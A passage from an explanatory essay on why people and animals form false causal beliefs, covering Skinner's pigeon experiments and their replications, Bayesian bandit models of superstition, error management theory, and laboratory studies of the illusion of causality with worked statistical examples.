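Real tests are seldom so decisive. Suppose a working coin prevents a loss that would otherwise happen on 1% of trips. One safe trip without the coin then lowers the fisher's estimate of the chance that it works from 10% to only 9.9%. Even if the coin works, the fisher would have to leave it out 299 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss. The fisher could get the same evidence without risking a loss by watching what happens to boats that don't drop coins, but only if their owners were willing to risk their nets.

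### Abbott and Sherratt's model

In 2011 Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt, biologists at Carleton University in Ottawa, published a formal model of this kind of problem. Their model is a version of the "two-armed bandit", an imaginary slot machine with two levers. Katatrepsis' *Evolution of superstition* (2011) gives the example of a gambler who knows that one lever returns 30 cents for each 25-cent bet but knows nothing about the other. On every turn the gambler can exploit, by pulling the lever that currently looks better, or explore, by pulling the one they would learn more from.

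Abbott and Sherratt's learner starts with a prior about the unknown lever and revises it after each pull. They worked out the best strategy for such a learner and asked how often it would lead to a superstition, which they defined as choosing the less profitable lever. According to their abstract, which accompanies *Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck* (Mills, 2011), superstitions are more likely when their drawbacks are small compared with their perceived benefits, and when the learner's prior favours them. The effect of the number of learning trials depends on the prior. As Mills explains it, people who believe in a lucky charm tend to lose faith as they use it more, while people who doubt it may have enough good experiences to start believing. A colleague at Carleton, writing in Katatrepsis, leaves out the doubters and says only that more time leads to fewer superstitions.

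More experience can have opposite effects, as an invented example with only two games shows. A player wins half of all games without a charm and half with one, but doesn't know the win rate with the charm. Carrying the charm is a nuisance equivalent to losing 0.05 of a win. A doubter starts by treating every possible win rate with the charm as equally likely, and so expects to win half the time. By Bayes' rule, one win with the charm raises this estimate to two thirds, and one loss lowers it to one third.

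A doubter with only one game to play leaves the charm at home, because playing with it looks worth 0.45 of a win and playing without it is worth 0.50. With two games, the doubter does slightly better by carrying the charm to the first and keeping it for the second only after a win, which has an expected value of 1.008 wins, against 1 for never carrying it. Half of all doubters will win the first game by luck and then carry a useless charm to the second. If the nuisance of carrying the charm were 0.06 of a win, none of them would try it.

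A believer starts as if the charm had already produced one win, and so expects to win two thirds of the time with it. This player carries the charm to the first game but gives it up after a loss, which lowers the estimate to one half. With a second game, therefore, half of the doubters end up carrying the charm, up from none, and half of the believers do, down from all.

In Foster and Kokko's model, animals respond to a link because responding benefits them on average. In Abbott and Sherratt's model, the player would do better without the charm, but the learning strategy that leads to its use is beneficial given how little the player knows at the start. Two players who start with the same beliefs and opportunities can end up with opposite habits because one of them happened to win the first game. With fixed probabilities, the best response would be the same for both. *The evolutionary background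 to (mis)understanding an uncertain world* (Wilkinson and Sherratt, 2019) accordingly treats superstitions as a by-product of adaptive learning.

The model shows that an ideal learner would sometimes be superstitious, but not that actual superstitions arise this way. Abbott told Mills that superstitions might also be left over from ancestral conditions, "sort of like cognitive wisdom teeth". The psychologist Peter Killeen admired the model but offered a simpler explanation, that people knock on wood because they enjoy the feeling of control it restores. If he is right, many people would keep a ritual even after a fair test suggested that it didn't work.

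### Where the prior comes from

Jan Beck and Wolfgang Forstmeier argued in 2007 that superstition is "the inevitable result" of an adaptive learning strategy, as Scientific American put it. They compared a learner to a statistician who has to decide how striking a coincidence must be before it counts as a pattern. Some errors are unavoidable, but experience makes them less common, partly because people learn what kinds of things can cause what.

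Suppose someone falls ill after eating an unfamiliar mushroom while wearing a new hat. Suppose also that falling ill is ten times as likely if the mushroom causes illness as if it does not, and that the same ratio applies to the hat. If the prior probability that the mushroom causes illness is 1 in 10, this one episode raises it to 53%. If the prior probability for the hat is 1 in 10,000, the episode raises it to only 0.1%, so the person can sensibly avoid the mushroom and keep wearing the hat.

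However, a prior's reliability depends on its source, and children learn many causal beliefs from adults without ever checking them. Someone brought up to be 99% sure that a ritual works would reach even odds only after seeing results 99 times more likely if the ritual is useless than if it works. The fisher could get such results only from trips without the coin, and someone that confident would be very unlikely to leave it behind.

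### Skinner's pigeons

The best-known evidence that animals learn false links comes from the American psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. Skinner kept eight pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

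Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements towards the floor. Skinner reasoned that each bird happened to be doing something when food arrived, and then did it more often. The more often a bird turned, the more likely it was to be turning when food next arrived, so the habit produced the coincidences that strengthened it.

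One of Skinner's birds had a habit of hopping from its right foot to its left. After Skinner switched off the feeder, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. It had been hopping rapidly but getting food only once a minute, so most hops had not been followed by food even when the feeder was on, and another hop without food gave little sign that anything had changed. Skinner compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck.

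Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the study with much closer recording, with an observer logging what each bird did and when. They gave four pigeons food on a timer, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Soon after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning or flapping their wings, which rarely coincided with food. Later in the interval, they settled into one activity that lasted until food came. In all four birds, this eventually became pecking at the wall that held the hopper.

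The switch to pecking is the strongest evidence against Skinner's explanation. In the first sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the hopper opening, which was also their most common behavior when food arrived. Accidental reward should have strengthened this habit, but the birds abruptly abandoned it and pecked the wall instead, in one case between the seventh and eighth sessions. Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that pigeons peck because they expect food, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated, but admitted that this would not explain every case. They also suspected that some of the striking movements Skinner described occurred early in the interval, when no food was due.

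Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, found hardly any pecking in most of their pigeons, and even less of the individual variation that Skinner had reported. After eating, the birds tended to walk away from the hopper, then return to step from side to side, bob their heads and bump their breasts against its wall. Timberlake and Lucas also trained two birds to peck and two to turn in circles, then switched them to food that came regardless of what they did. The trained habits faded quickly, and these birds moved to the wall like the others. On Skinner's account, the habits should have been more likely to persist because they were already frequent. In another experiment, food was withheld whenever a bird stayed near the hopper, but all four birds still went there at first, and one never stopped.

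They concluded that regular feeding brings out a pigeon's normal ways of searching for food, which depend on its surroundings. When they moved the food hopper to the floor in the middle of a large chamber, the birds circled around it as if looking for grain on the ground. Other species fit this explanation. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reports that ring-necked doves on similar schedules behave much like pigeons, while chickens scratch and peck at the floor.

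Skinner remained unconvinced, and in the later book *Upon Further Reflection* he said he had repeated the demonstration many times in lectures and always got "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography". But he had recorded only one bird's behaviour mechanically, and the systematic studies found far more similarity between birds than he did. Timberlake and Lucas did find that rewards could modify the birds' movements within limits, so coincidences may have helped shape them. Even so, a hungry pigeon can search where food usually appears without having linked the food to its own movements.

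### Can pigeons tell what they caused?

Killeen tested the question more directly in an experiment published in 1978. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) describes and repeats it. A pigeon pecked at a lit key until the light went out. Sometimes a peck had turned it off, and sometimes the apparatus had done so independently. The bird could then earn food by choosing one side key if its peck had turned off the light and the other if it hadn't. Killeen's pigeons chose correctly 80–90% of the time.

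The pigeons made more mistakes when the light went out by coincidence just after a peck. They also favoured whichever answer earned more food. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was good, but their criterion shifted with the rewards. Killeen concluded that animals can usually tell what they have caused, and that they act superstitiously because something biases them towards it.

Gomes-Ng and colleagues got a similar result with six pigeons when the event was a light going out. The birds did worse when it was a three-second blackout, and their accuracy fell close to chance when it was food. This is a problem for Killeen's conclusion, because the event in Skinner's experiment was food. However, the birds had to turn away from the keys and eat before they could answer, so they may have lost track of what had happened. They also had no general tendency to answer "I did it". They favoured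 the right-hand key whatever it meant, possibly because of where their perches were. Poor sensitivity would make a bird miss events it had caused as well as claim events it hadn't, so it can't by itself explain why an animal would keep attributing food to its own actions when they did not produce it.

### How people bias their own evidence

Attempts to produce Skinner's effect in people have had modest results. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite a study in which Ono gave 20 students three levers that did nothing. Only three students developed a consistent superstitious habit. Ingvarsson and Fernandez also point out that people who have received instructions form theories about a task, so a strange habit may come from an explicit guess and have little to do with accidental reward.

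The same review describes a study by Aeschleman and colleagues that is closer to the fisher's problem. Some participants had to try to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen, although nothing they did affected it. In two experiments, those who saw the word only every six minutes, or never, were more confident that they had found a way to control it than those who saw it every few seconds. When a bad event is rare, almost anything people do to prevent it will seem to work.

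People also choose when to use a remedy. Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026), in *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, use rainmaking as an example. As a drought continues, people try increasingly desperate measures. Since it will rain eventually, the measures they leave until last are the most likely to come just before the rain, so people credit them with causing it. The paper's main hypothesis is that the feeling of free will is itself a superstition, which people learn because brain activity that prepares a movement regularly comes just before the movement. Kansala and colleagues offer no new data for this hypothesis, and they rely on Skinner's original interpretation of the pigeons without addressing the evidence against it. The rainmaking example doesn't depend on the pigeons, but they did not test it.

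Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2015), in *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, studied the evidence people collect for themselves. They asked 64 psychology students to act as doctors and decide, for each of 40 patients, whether to give a fictitious medicine. Patients recovered 75% of the time with or without it. The students gave it to 72% of their patients on average and rated its effectiveness at 54 out of 100, although the correct rating was zero.

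At those rates, a student would see about 22 recoveries with the medicine and 8 without it. The same proportion of patients recovers either way, but someone who mainly notices treated patients getting better will find 22 successes impressive. A student who treated everybody would see 30 recoveries and have no untreated patients for comparison.

Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about witchcraft, precognition and other paranormal beliefs gave the useless medicine more often (a correlation of 0.39) and rated it as more effective (0.28). When Blanco and colleagues controlled for how often each student had used the medicine, the correlation between paranormal belief and the rating fell to 0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Paranormal belief had no detectable relation to the use or rating of a second medicine that worked, so the believers were not just giving high ratings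 to everything.

Blanco and colleagues take this as a sign that believers develop stronger causal illusions because they see a more lopsided sample. But the order of events is uncertain, because students chose treatments and formed opinions over the same 40 patients, and anyone who began to think the medicine worked would naturally give it more often. The study also cannot establish why believers used the medicine more. They may have been looking for confirmation or trying to cure people. If they were trying to cure people, their reasons resembled the fisher's, since every patient they left untreated for comparison might have been one they could have helped.

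Some evidence suggests that the sample affects the belief. Blanco and colleagues cite earlier work in which people told to obtain as many good outcomes as possible used the candidate cause more often and developed stronger illusions. The groups differed in the instructions they were given, so existing beliefs are a less likely explanation for the result.

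## Whether the argument supports false beliefs or only cautious actions

In Nesse's lion example, an animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. If the chance is 2%, it should flee while believing that there is almost certainly no lion. The threshold, c/b, already accounts for the unequal harms of the two errors, and p is the true probability.

An animal that also exaggerated p would count the danger twice. Suppose it triples every probability. When the true chance of a lion is 0.5%, it will act as though the chance were 1.5% and flee, using 100 calories to avoid an average loss of 50 (0.5% of the 10,000 it would lose in an attack). It may also need the same probability for other decisions. A 2% chance of a lion may justify running from a waterhole, but abandoning the whole valley might be worthwhile only above 20%. If evolution had inflated the animal's estimate from 2%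 to 60% to make it run, the animal would abandon the valley too.

The inequality therefore supports a low threshold for action, and someone can take a precaution against an unlikely danger without believing the danger is real. The inequality doesn't yet explain apophenia, because people with causal illusions think the connection is real, and Conrad's patients were certain of it.

### McKay and Efferson's distinction

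McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, argued that error management theory had failed to distinguish clearly between two kinds of bias. In their terms, behaviour is biased when it produces one type of error more often than another. Cognition is biased when someone's beliefs differ systematically from those that Bayes' rule would produce from the same evidence. A farm winnower, which blows light chaff away from heavier grain, can have the first bias without the second because it has no beliefs. If losing wheat is worse than keeping chaff, the farmer turns the blower down, and the machine then keeps chaff more often than it loses wheat.

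Their human example is George Clooney in a bar. Suppose he minds missing an opportunity so much more than being rejected that approaching a woman is worthwhile if his chance of success is above 1%. Suppose also that 2% of women would welcome him. If he knows this, he will approach every woman he meets, and 98% will reject him. His estimate of his chances is exactly right, though an onlooker might think he was deluded about his charms.

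If wrongly doing nothing is z times as harmful as wrongly acting, acting is better on average when the probability that action is needed is above 1/(1 + z). For the rustling grass, z is (b − c)/c, which gives the familiar threshold of c/b. The threshold falls from 50% when the two errors are equally harmful to 33% when z is 2 and 9% when z is 10. Raising z from 10 to 20 lowers it only to 5%. A modest difference in harm can therefore change behaviour a great deal without any change in belief.

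McKay and Efferson also showed how little we can infer about someone's beliefs from their behaviour. Clooney might start approaching more women because he thinks more of them will welcome him, because he now minds missed opportunities more, or because he is more confident that he is somewhere a rejection won't embarrass him. An observer would see the same behaviour in each case.

Foster and Kokko avoided the problem by defining superstition as behaviour and leaving psychology out of their model. In *The evolution of error* (2013), Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the model then applies to bacteria as well as people. But it means the model cannot explain why anyone holds a superstitious belief, as the psychologist Bruce Hood objected in The Independent. Kansala and colleagues instead define superstitions as private convictions that may never affect what a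 person does. Under their definition, someone who believes in fate but lives no differently is superstitious, and someone who touches wood from habit, expecting nothing, is not. Foster and Kokko's definition gives the opposite result in both cases.

### Limits on calculation

Defenders of error management theory rely on the fact that the perfect calculator in this objection doesn't exist. To apply pb > c, a brain would need estimates of p, b and c, but animals seldom find out how their mistakes affected their reproduction. Johnson and colleagues argue that a built-in bias may need less energy than the full calculation, work faster, or be easier to evolve from existing brain circuits. Natural selection can also get stuck on a biased design, because each step has to be beneficial, and it can't reach a better design if the ones in between would be worse.

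A false belief could then help. Suppose that an animal can act only on what it considers more likely than not, and that b is 50 and c is 1. It should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 2%. If it multiplies the odds of danger by 49, it will mistake a 2% chance for a 50% chance and run at the right times. The inflated belief helps by compensating for the animal's crude way of making decisions. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues draw a related distinction in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, arguing that cognitive biases can be optimal but biases in outcomes are suboptimal.

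McKay and Efferson accept this reply in principle but point out that Haselton and Nettle had not stated the assumption on which it depends. For the listeners who heard approaching sounds arrive too early, the best design would estimate the arrival time correctly and then start preparing in good time. The estimates should be early on average, rather than late, only if something prevents them from being accurate, and nobody has established what that something is. Perhaps the brain is a general-purpose system in which improving one ability makes another worse, but many evolutionary psychologists think that the mind consists of specialised parts, which selection could improve separately. Another possibility is that accurate inference would require too much brain tissue.

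Johnson and colleagues support their case with Kahneman and Tversky's conclusion that people are "not Bayesian at all". That conclusion is compatible with evolved biases but does not establish their direction, since someone who ignores Bayes' rule can underestimate danger as easily as exaggerate it. The argument from speed may even support cautious action without false belief, because an animal with no time to calculate can jump away from a snake-like shape before it has formed any belief about snakes.

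### Beliefs that change the odds

In all these examples the belief has no effect on p, but sometimes a belief does change it. Suppose a climber has a 30% chance of reaching a summit if she estimates her chances accurately, but believing they are 60% makes her try harder and raises them to 40%. Her belief is still false, but if nothing else would make her try harder, a low threshold for action would not give her the same benefit.

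McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), looked for false beliefs that evolved because the beliefs themselves were useful. They first set aside delusions caused by a malfunction, such as mirrored-self misidentification, in which patients take their own reflection for a stranger. One patient had trouble processing faces, and another could no longer understand how mirrors work. Other people have these impairments without the delusion, so researchers proposed a second fault in how patients evaluate implausible explanations.

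They found that most error management examples need not involve false beliefs either. People look both ways before crossing an empty road, even when they are almost sure that no car is coming. If they had to stake their lives on it, they would probably bet that there was no car. They believe only that a car might be coming, and that belief is true even if the road is empty.

McKay and Dennett also considered whether the mind has something like a shear pin, the metal pin in a boat's drive that snaps when the propeller hits a log and so protects the engine. Under extreme stress, the mind might similarly stop rejecting comforting falsehoods. After a car accident left one musician quadriplegic, his partner cut off all contact and began another relationship. He developed a delusion that she was still faithful to him, which his doctor thought protected him from despair. But he had also suffered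 severe head injuries, so the delusion may have come from brain damage rather than a protective mechanism. Even if it comforted him, natural selection favours traits that help people leave descendants, whether or not those traits make them happier.

Religious belief was another candidate. In an experiment by Bering, McLeod and Shackelford, students cheated less on a computer task after someone casually mentioned that the ghost of a dead graduate student had recently appeared in the testing room. The researchers did not record whether the students believed in ghosts. McKay and Dennett suggest that the students may only have "alieved" in the ghost. The philosopher Tamar Gendler uses this word for an automatic reaction that resembles belief, such as trembling on the glass floor of the Grand Canyon Skywalk while knowing that it is safe. Many superstitions could also be aliefs, since a person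 can feel uneasy about walking under a ladder without thinking that it brings bad luck.

The only false beliefs that McKay and Dennett accepted as adaptive were positive illusions, unrealistically favourable beliefs about one's abilities, future or control over events. In the studies they cite, patients with HIV or AIDS who were unrealistically optimistic about their illness deteriorated more slowly and lived longer. This evidence is correlational, and patients may have been optimistic partly because they felt less ill. In another study, 95% of people rated their partner above the average partner on qualities such as intelligence and warmth, which might help couples stay together while they raise children. The philosopher Ruth Millikan (2010), in *It is likely misbelief never has a function*, questioned whether even positive illusions qualify. According to McKay and Dennett (2009), in *Our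 evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, other commentators thought useful false beliefs were so obviously widespread that the question hardly needed asking.

An exaggerated sense of control is the only positive illusion about links between events. It can lead people to think they caused results they did not. It may be useful if it keeps them trying when effort matters, which could help explain the fisher's faith in the coin. It does not explain well why someone would believe that strangers' gestures carry a hidden message, because that belief gives them nothing to try harder at.

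### Experiments that could separate belief from caution

To show that people hold a biased belief, an experimenter has to rule out that they are only avoiding the worse error. One way is to make both errors equally harmful. Wilke and Barrett did this in a computer game in which people searched for fruit and other resources, predicting before each attempt whether it would succeed. People expected successes and failures to come in streaks, although the sequences were as random as coin tosses.

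McKay and Efferson consider this suggestive but not conclusive. In a random sequence every guess is as good as any other, so even people who knew it was random would have lost nothing by guessing streaks. They propose telling people in advance that a sequence contains 50 successes and 50 failures in random order. After two successes, only 48 of the remaining 98 attempts can succeed, so an accurate player should predict a failure. Alternatively, the experimenter could toss two coins in turn, one biased towards heads and the other towards tails. Anyone who kept predicting streaks would then lose money, which would be much better evidence of a false belief.

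Another method is to give different people the same evidence. In a 1982 study by Antonia Abbey, hidden observers watched a man and a woman who had just met talk to each other. Male observers rated the woman's sexual interest higher than female observers did. The two groups could not both be right, and caution about missed opportunities probably does not explain the difference, because the observers were not deciding whether to approach anyone. But their own experiences may have given them different expectations. If so, their ratings should move closer together as they watch more of the same behaviour.

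Efferson and colleagues varied the losses and the possible source of bias separately. About 670 people took turns guessing whether a hidden state was red or blue. Blue was twice as likely, and each person saw a private hint that was correct 60% of the time. A red hint raised the probability of red from 33% to 43%, and a blue hint lowered it to 25%. When both errors cost the same amount of money, someone relying only on the odds and the hint should always have guessed blue. When missing red cost twice as much, red became the better guess whenever its probability was above one third, so the same person should have guessed red after every red hint. The share of red guesses rose from 16.9% to 58.8%. People did not follow the rule exactly, but the change in incentives had a large effect even though the odds and the accuracy of the hints stayed the same.

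The experimenters tested for biased beliefs by changing the wording for some participants. For the red state, they wrote "we will reward you" or "we will punish you" instead of a neutral statement that income would rise or fall. This was supposed to trigger an evolved tendency to suspect hidden agents and so increase guesses of red, but it had no detectable effect. Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have been too weak. Their model also predicts that a mild bias will be hard to find, because evidence usually moves people's beliefs towards the truth anyway. They recommend looking for it where beliefs are already nearly accurate, since a bias can then only pull them away from the truth.

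Listeners hear an approaching sound as arriving before it does. This is a better candidate for an evolved false perception, because the listeners were reporting what they heard and did not have to get out of the way. But the error concerns the timing of a real event. Similar evidence for causal links would have to show that people overestimate a contingency even when they gain nothing by it.

### Two hundred possible causes

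Menon's objection about the number of false associations is more serious for someone who has to search for causes. Suppose a person with a recurring illness considers 200 possible triggers, of which 2 are real. A lenient test detects 80% of real triggers and wrongly accepts 5% of harmless ones. On average, it will accept 1.6 real triggers (80% of 2) and 9.9 false ones (5% of 198). A stricter test that detects 50% of real triggers and wrongly accepts 0.1% of harmless ones will accept, on average, 1 real trigger and about 0.2 false ones.

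With the lenient test, the person finds 0.6 more real triggers but also accepts 9.7 more false ones, so the test is better only if missing a real trigger is more than about 16 times as harmful as avoiding a harmless one. That may well be true if the illness is dangerous and the triggers are easy to avoid. The person could then sensibly avoid all 11 or 12 suspects, but should still think that any particular one is probably harmless, because only 14% of them are real.

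With 2,000 candidates and still 2 real triggers, missing a trigger would have to be about 163 times as harmful as a false alarm for the lenient test to be better. The rule from signal detection theory already accounts for this. The danger is that a person or species keeps using a criterion that suited a short list of plausible causes when the list is very long.

But reducing the number of errors is not always the right goal. McKay and Efferson imagine an airport guard who looks for a trait that 99% of terrorists and 20% of other travellers have. Even if one traveller in ten were a terrorist, a traveller with the trait would more likely be innocent. A guard who wanted only to be right as often as possible would therefore search nobody and catch no terrorists.

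The more hypotheses scientists test, the more likely they are to get a false positive by chance. If a researcher tests 20 useless drugs and accepts any result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one drug will appear to work. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a researcher running 200 tests would use a threshold of 0.025% for each. Geneticists who scan about a million variants for links to a disease use a threshold of 1 in 20 million for the same reason. Tests this strict miss many real effects, so in exploratory work researchers often limit the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false results among those they accept.

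In everyday life, people rarely know how many tests they have run. Wagenaar's roulette players did not count all the relations between numbers they would have found striking. A coincidence that seems very unlikely on its own may be almost certain to occur in some form.

### When the costs have changed

A threshold that evolved for avoiding predators may be harmful where false alarms do more damage. Johnson and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the harm that errors did in the past and the harm they do now. Suppose an untreated disease does 50 units of harm, and an operation prevents all of it but does 10 units of harm. Operating is worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 20%. If doctors used the 2% threshold that suits an animal losing 1 unit by running, they would operate on patients with a 5% chance of disease. For every 1,000 such patients, the operations would prevent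 2,500 units of harm and cause 10,000.

In finance, an investor can lose about as much by trusting a useless trading rule as by ignoring a good one, in which case the threshold for trusting a rule should be 50%. An investor can also test thousands of rules on past prices, and some will appear to work by chance. Johnson and colleagues note that people imagine a large prize more easily than a small probability, so more of them enter a lottery when the jackpot grows, although their chance of winning remains tiny. These entrants are responding to the size of the prize (b) and largely ignoring the probability of winning it (p).

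Other people's reactions can also make a low threshold more harmful. According to *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* (2022), individuals in large groups should avoid strong initial biases towards the safer error, because one person's false alarm can set off a cascade of others. A bias that helps an animal on its own could therefore cause a stampede in a crowd.

The harm from a mismatch also depends on whether people have inherited a false belief or only a cautious policy. Participants in Efferson and colleagues' experiment changed their guesses when the incentives changed. If doctors and investors are equally flexible, accurate information about the harm from false alarms should raise their thresholds for acting. If they overestimate the probability of danger, they will act too often even with a correct threshold, and will need better evidence about how often the danger is real.

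Changing the threshold always reduces one error by increasing the other, but better sensitivity can reduce both, as the comparison of observers A and C showed. The strict test for triggers was also more sensitive than the lenient one. If the person had kept the lenient test and raised its criterion until they wrongly accepted 0.1% of harmless triggers, they would have detected only 27% of real ones, assuming the normal curves used earlier. Repeating the lenient test on new evidence and accepting only the triggers that pass both times would also improve sensitivity.

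| Test applied to 200 candidates | Real triggers accepted | False triggers accepted | Share of accepted triggers that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient test | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14% |
| Lenient test with a higher criterion | 0.5 | 0.2 | 73% |
| Stricter, more sensitive test | 1.0 | 0.2 | 83% |
| Lenient test, repeated on new evidence | 1.3 | 0.5 | 72% |

If the two sets of evidence are independent, repeating the test removes 95% of the false triggers that passed the first time and only a fifth of the real ones. McKay and Dennett remark that a smoke detector that caught every fire and never gave a false alarm would be the one to buy. Frequent false alarms are worth tolerating only while no such detector exists. An animal often can't wait for a second rustle, but a doctor can usually repeat a test before operating, and an investor can try a rule on new prices before risking any money.

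## How false causal judgements arise in the laboratory

Psychologists mostly study causal illusions with a simple computer task in which participants gain nothing by giving a high or low rating. In the version used in *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality* (Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute, 2021), participants imagine they are doctors testing whether Batatrim, a fictitious drug, cures the crises of Lindsay Syndrome, a fictitious and dangerous disease. The screen shows one patient at a time, with a picture of the drug if the patient took it and the same picture crossed out if not. Participants guess whether the patient will get over the crisis, then see what happened. After every nine patients, they can ask for more records or rate the drug from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

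Each set of nine patients contained the same mixture:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 4 (a) | 2 (b) |
| Did not take the drug | 2 (c) | 1 (d) |

Among the treated patients, 4 out of 6 recovered. Among the untreated patients, 2 out of 3 did. The contingency is therefore

ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d) = 0.67 − 0.67 = 0.

The correct rating is zero, but 100 adults who did the task online gave an average of 43.3. In a second study, 61 students who could stop after any patient gave an average of 42.8. Only 12 of these 161 people recognised that the drug had no effect. Forty-six of the adults stopped after nine patients, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit. But the students looked at 33 patients on average, and their ratings were about as high.

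### Frequent causes and frequent outcomes

The illusion is stronger when the outcome is common. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* describes one of the first demonstrations, in which people chose whether to press a button and then saw whether a light came on. Even when pressing made no difference, they judged the button and the light to be more closely related if the light came on often. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (Chow, Goldwater and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect with a useless drug. In one of its experiments, people decided how many of 40 patients would receive the drug, saw the totals on a single screen and rated the drug from −100 (makes the disease worse) to 100 (treats it effectively). The average rating was 19.4 when 80% of patients recovered and 7.3 when 20% did. Since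 the totals were in front of them, poor memory is unlikely to explain the difference.

The illusion also tends to be stronger when the supposed cause is often present. Torres, Barberia and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2022), in *Causal illusion in the core of pseudoscientific beliefs*, let 100 students test whether a switch controlled a light bulb, which lit up 75% of the time whether or not they pressed it. On average, the students pressed the switch on 60% of trials and rated its control at 50 out of 100. Those who pressed more often gave higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.41). Some may have pressed more because they already thought the switch worked. However, Chow and colleagues cite experiments in which the researchers decided how often the cause was present, and these also found stronger illusions when it was frequent.

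Taking a useless drug will coincide with recovery more often when both are common. If 48 patients each have a 75% chance of taking the drug and a 75% chance of recovering, 27 will do both on average. At 50% the number falls to 12, and at 25% to 3. Many everyday remedies resemble the first case. *Illusions of causality*, a review of this research, points out that alternative medicine is a preferred treatment in the United States for back pain, which often gets better by itself.

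Frequent recovery also makes a useless drug harder to recognise. Suppose a drug, if it works, cures a quarter of the patients who would not otherwise recover. Among 20 treated patients, it would raise the number of recoveries from 16 to 17 if 80% recover anyway, and from 4 to 8 if 20% do. Someone who starts out 50% sure that the drug works, knows the usual recovery rate and sees only the usual number recover should still be 45% sure in the first case, but only 14% sure in the second. Chow and colleagues suggest that people start the task expecting a drug to work, and that they see little to change their minds when recovery is common.

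### Does the illusion fade with experience?

In 1972 the American psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a learning rule for conditioning, which other researchers later applied to human causal judgements. After each trial, the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome, V, changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV).

Here λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, which is the learner's prediction. The difference between λ and ΣV is the prediction error. The numbers α and β set the speed of learning and depend on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are.

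The setting in which the patients appear counts as a cue too, because it is present on every trial and patients sometimes recover without the drug. In their simulations, Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, used values that change the drug's strength by 24% of each prediction error and the background's strength by 12%. With these values, one set of nine patients in an arbitrary order gives the following results:

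| Patient | Drug? | Recovered? | Prediction | Error | Drug strength afterwards | Background strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 0.00 | +1.00 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.36 | +0.64 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 4 | Yes | No | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 0.44 | +0.56 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 6 | No | No | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
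| 7 | No | Yes | 0.24 | +0.76 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | 0.70 | +0.30 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 9 | Yes | No | 0.81 | −0.81 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The drug ends with a strength of 0.24 although its contingency is zero. It gains strength from the early recoveries because the background is still too weak to predict them. With more patients, the background's strength rises towards 0.67, the true recovery rate, and the drug's falls towards zero.

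The rule also explains why frequent events matter. If treatment and recovery each have a probability of 75%, the drug's average strength peaks at about 0.41 around the ninth patient. It should then fall to about 0.20 after 48 patients and to less than 0.01 after 288. If each has a probability of 50%, the peak is only 0.21.

Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro tested this prediction with 150 psychology students. Half rated the drug after 48 patients and half after 288, with both probabilities at 75%. The second group's average rating was 55.3, almost the same as the first group's. The results were 5.4 times as likely if the number of patients made no difference as if it did, which is moderate evidence against the rule's prediction.

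The students kept learning as they saw more patients. Among the first 48 patients, they predicted recovery for 50% of those who were untreated. Among the last 48, students in the longer version predicted it for 73%, close to the true rate. But when the experimenters asked about 100 new patients, these students expected 72 to recover with the drug and only 58 without it.

Moreno-Fernández and colleagues similarly found no detectable relation between how many patients participants chose to see and the ratings they gave. The number of patients therefore could not explain why people who jumped to conclusions in another task had stronger illusions.

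A reasonable expectation that drugs work cannot explain why the illusion persists either. Suppose 75% of patients recover with or without the drug. Someone who began 50% sure that the drug would cure a quarter of the patients who would not otherwise recover should be 39% sure after seeing 48 patients and 7% sure after 288.

Repeated questioning did seem to help. The students who rated the drug after 48 patients went on to see the other 240, rating it again after every 48. Their last rating averaged 43.8, compared with 55.3 for students who saw the same number of patients but rated the drug only at the end. With each rating, the first group also estimated how many patients would recover with and without the drug, which may have led them to compare the two.

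### Counting coincidences too heavily

Another explanation is that people give too much weight to patients who took the drug and recovered. Psychologists call this cell weighting. In one version, each number in the table has its own weight, w:

weighted ΔP = w<sub>a</sub>a/(w<sub>a</sub>a + w<sub>b</sub>b) − w<sub>c</sub>c/(w<sub>c</sub>c + w<sub>d</sub>d).

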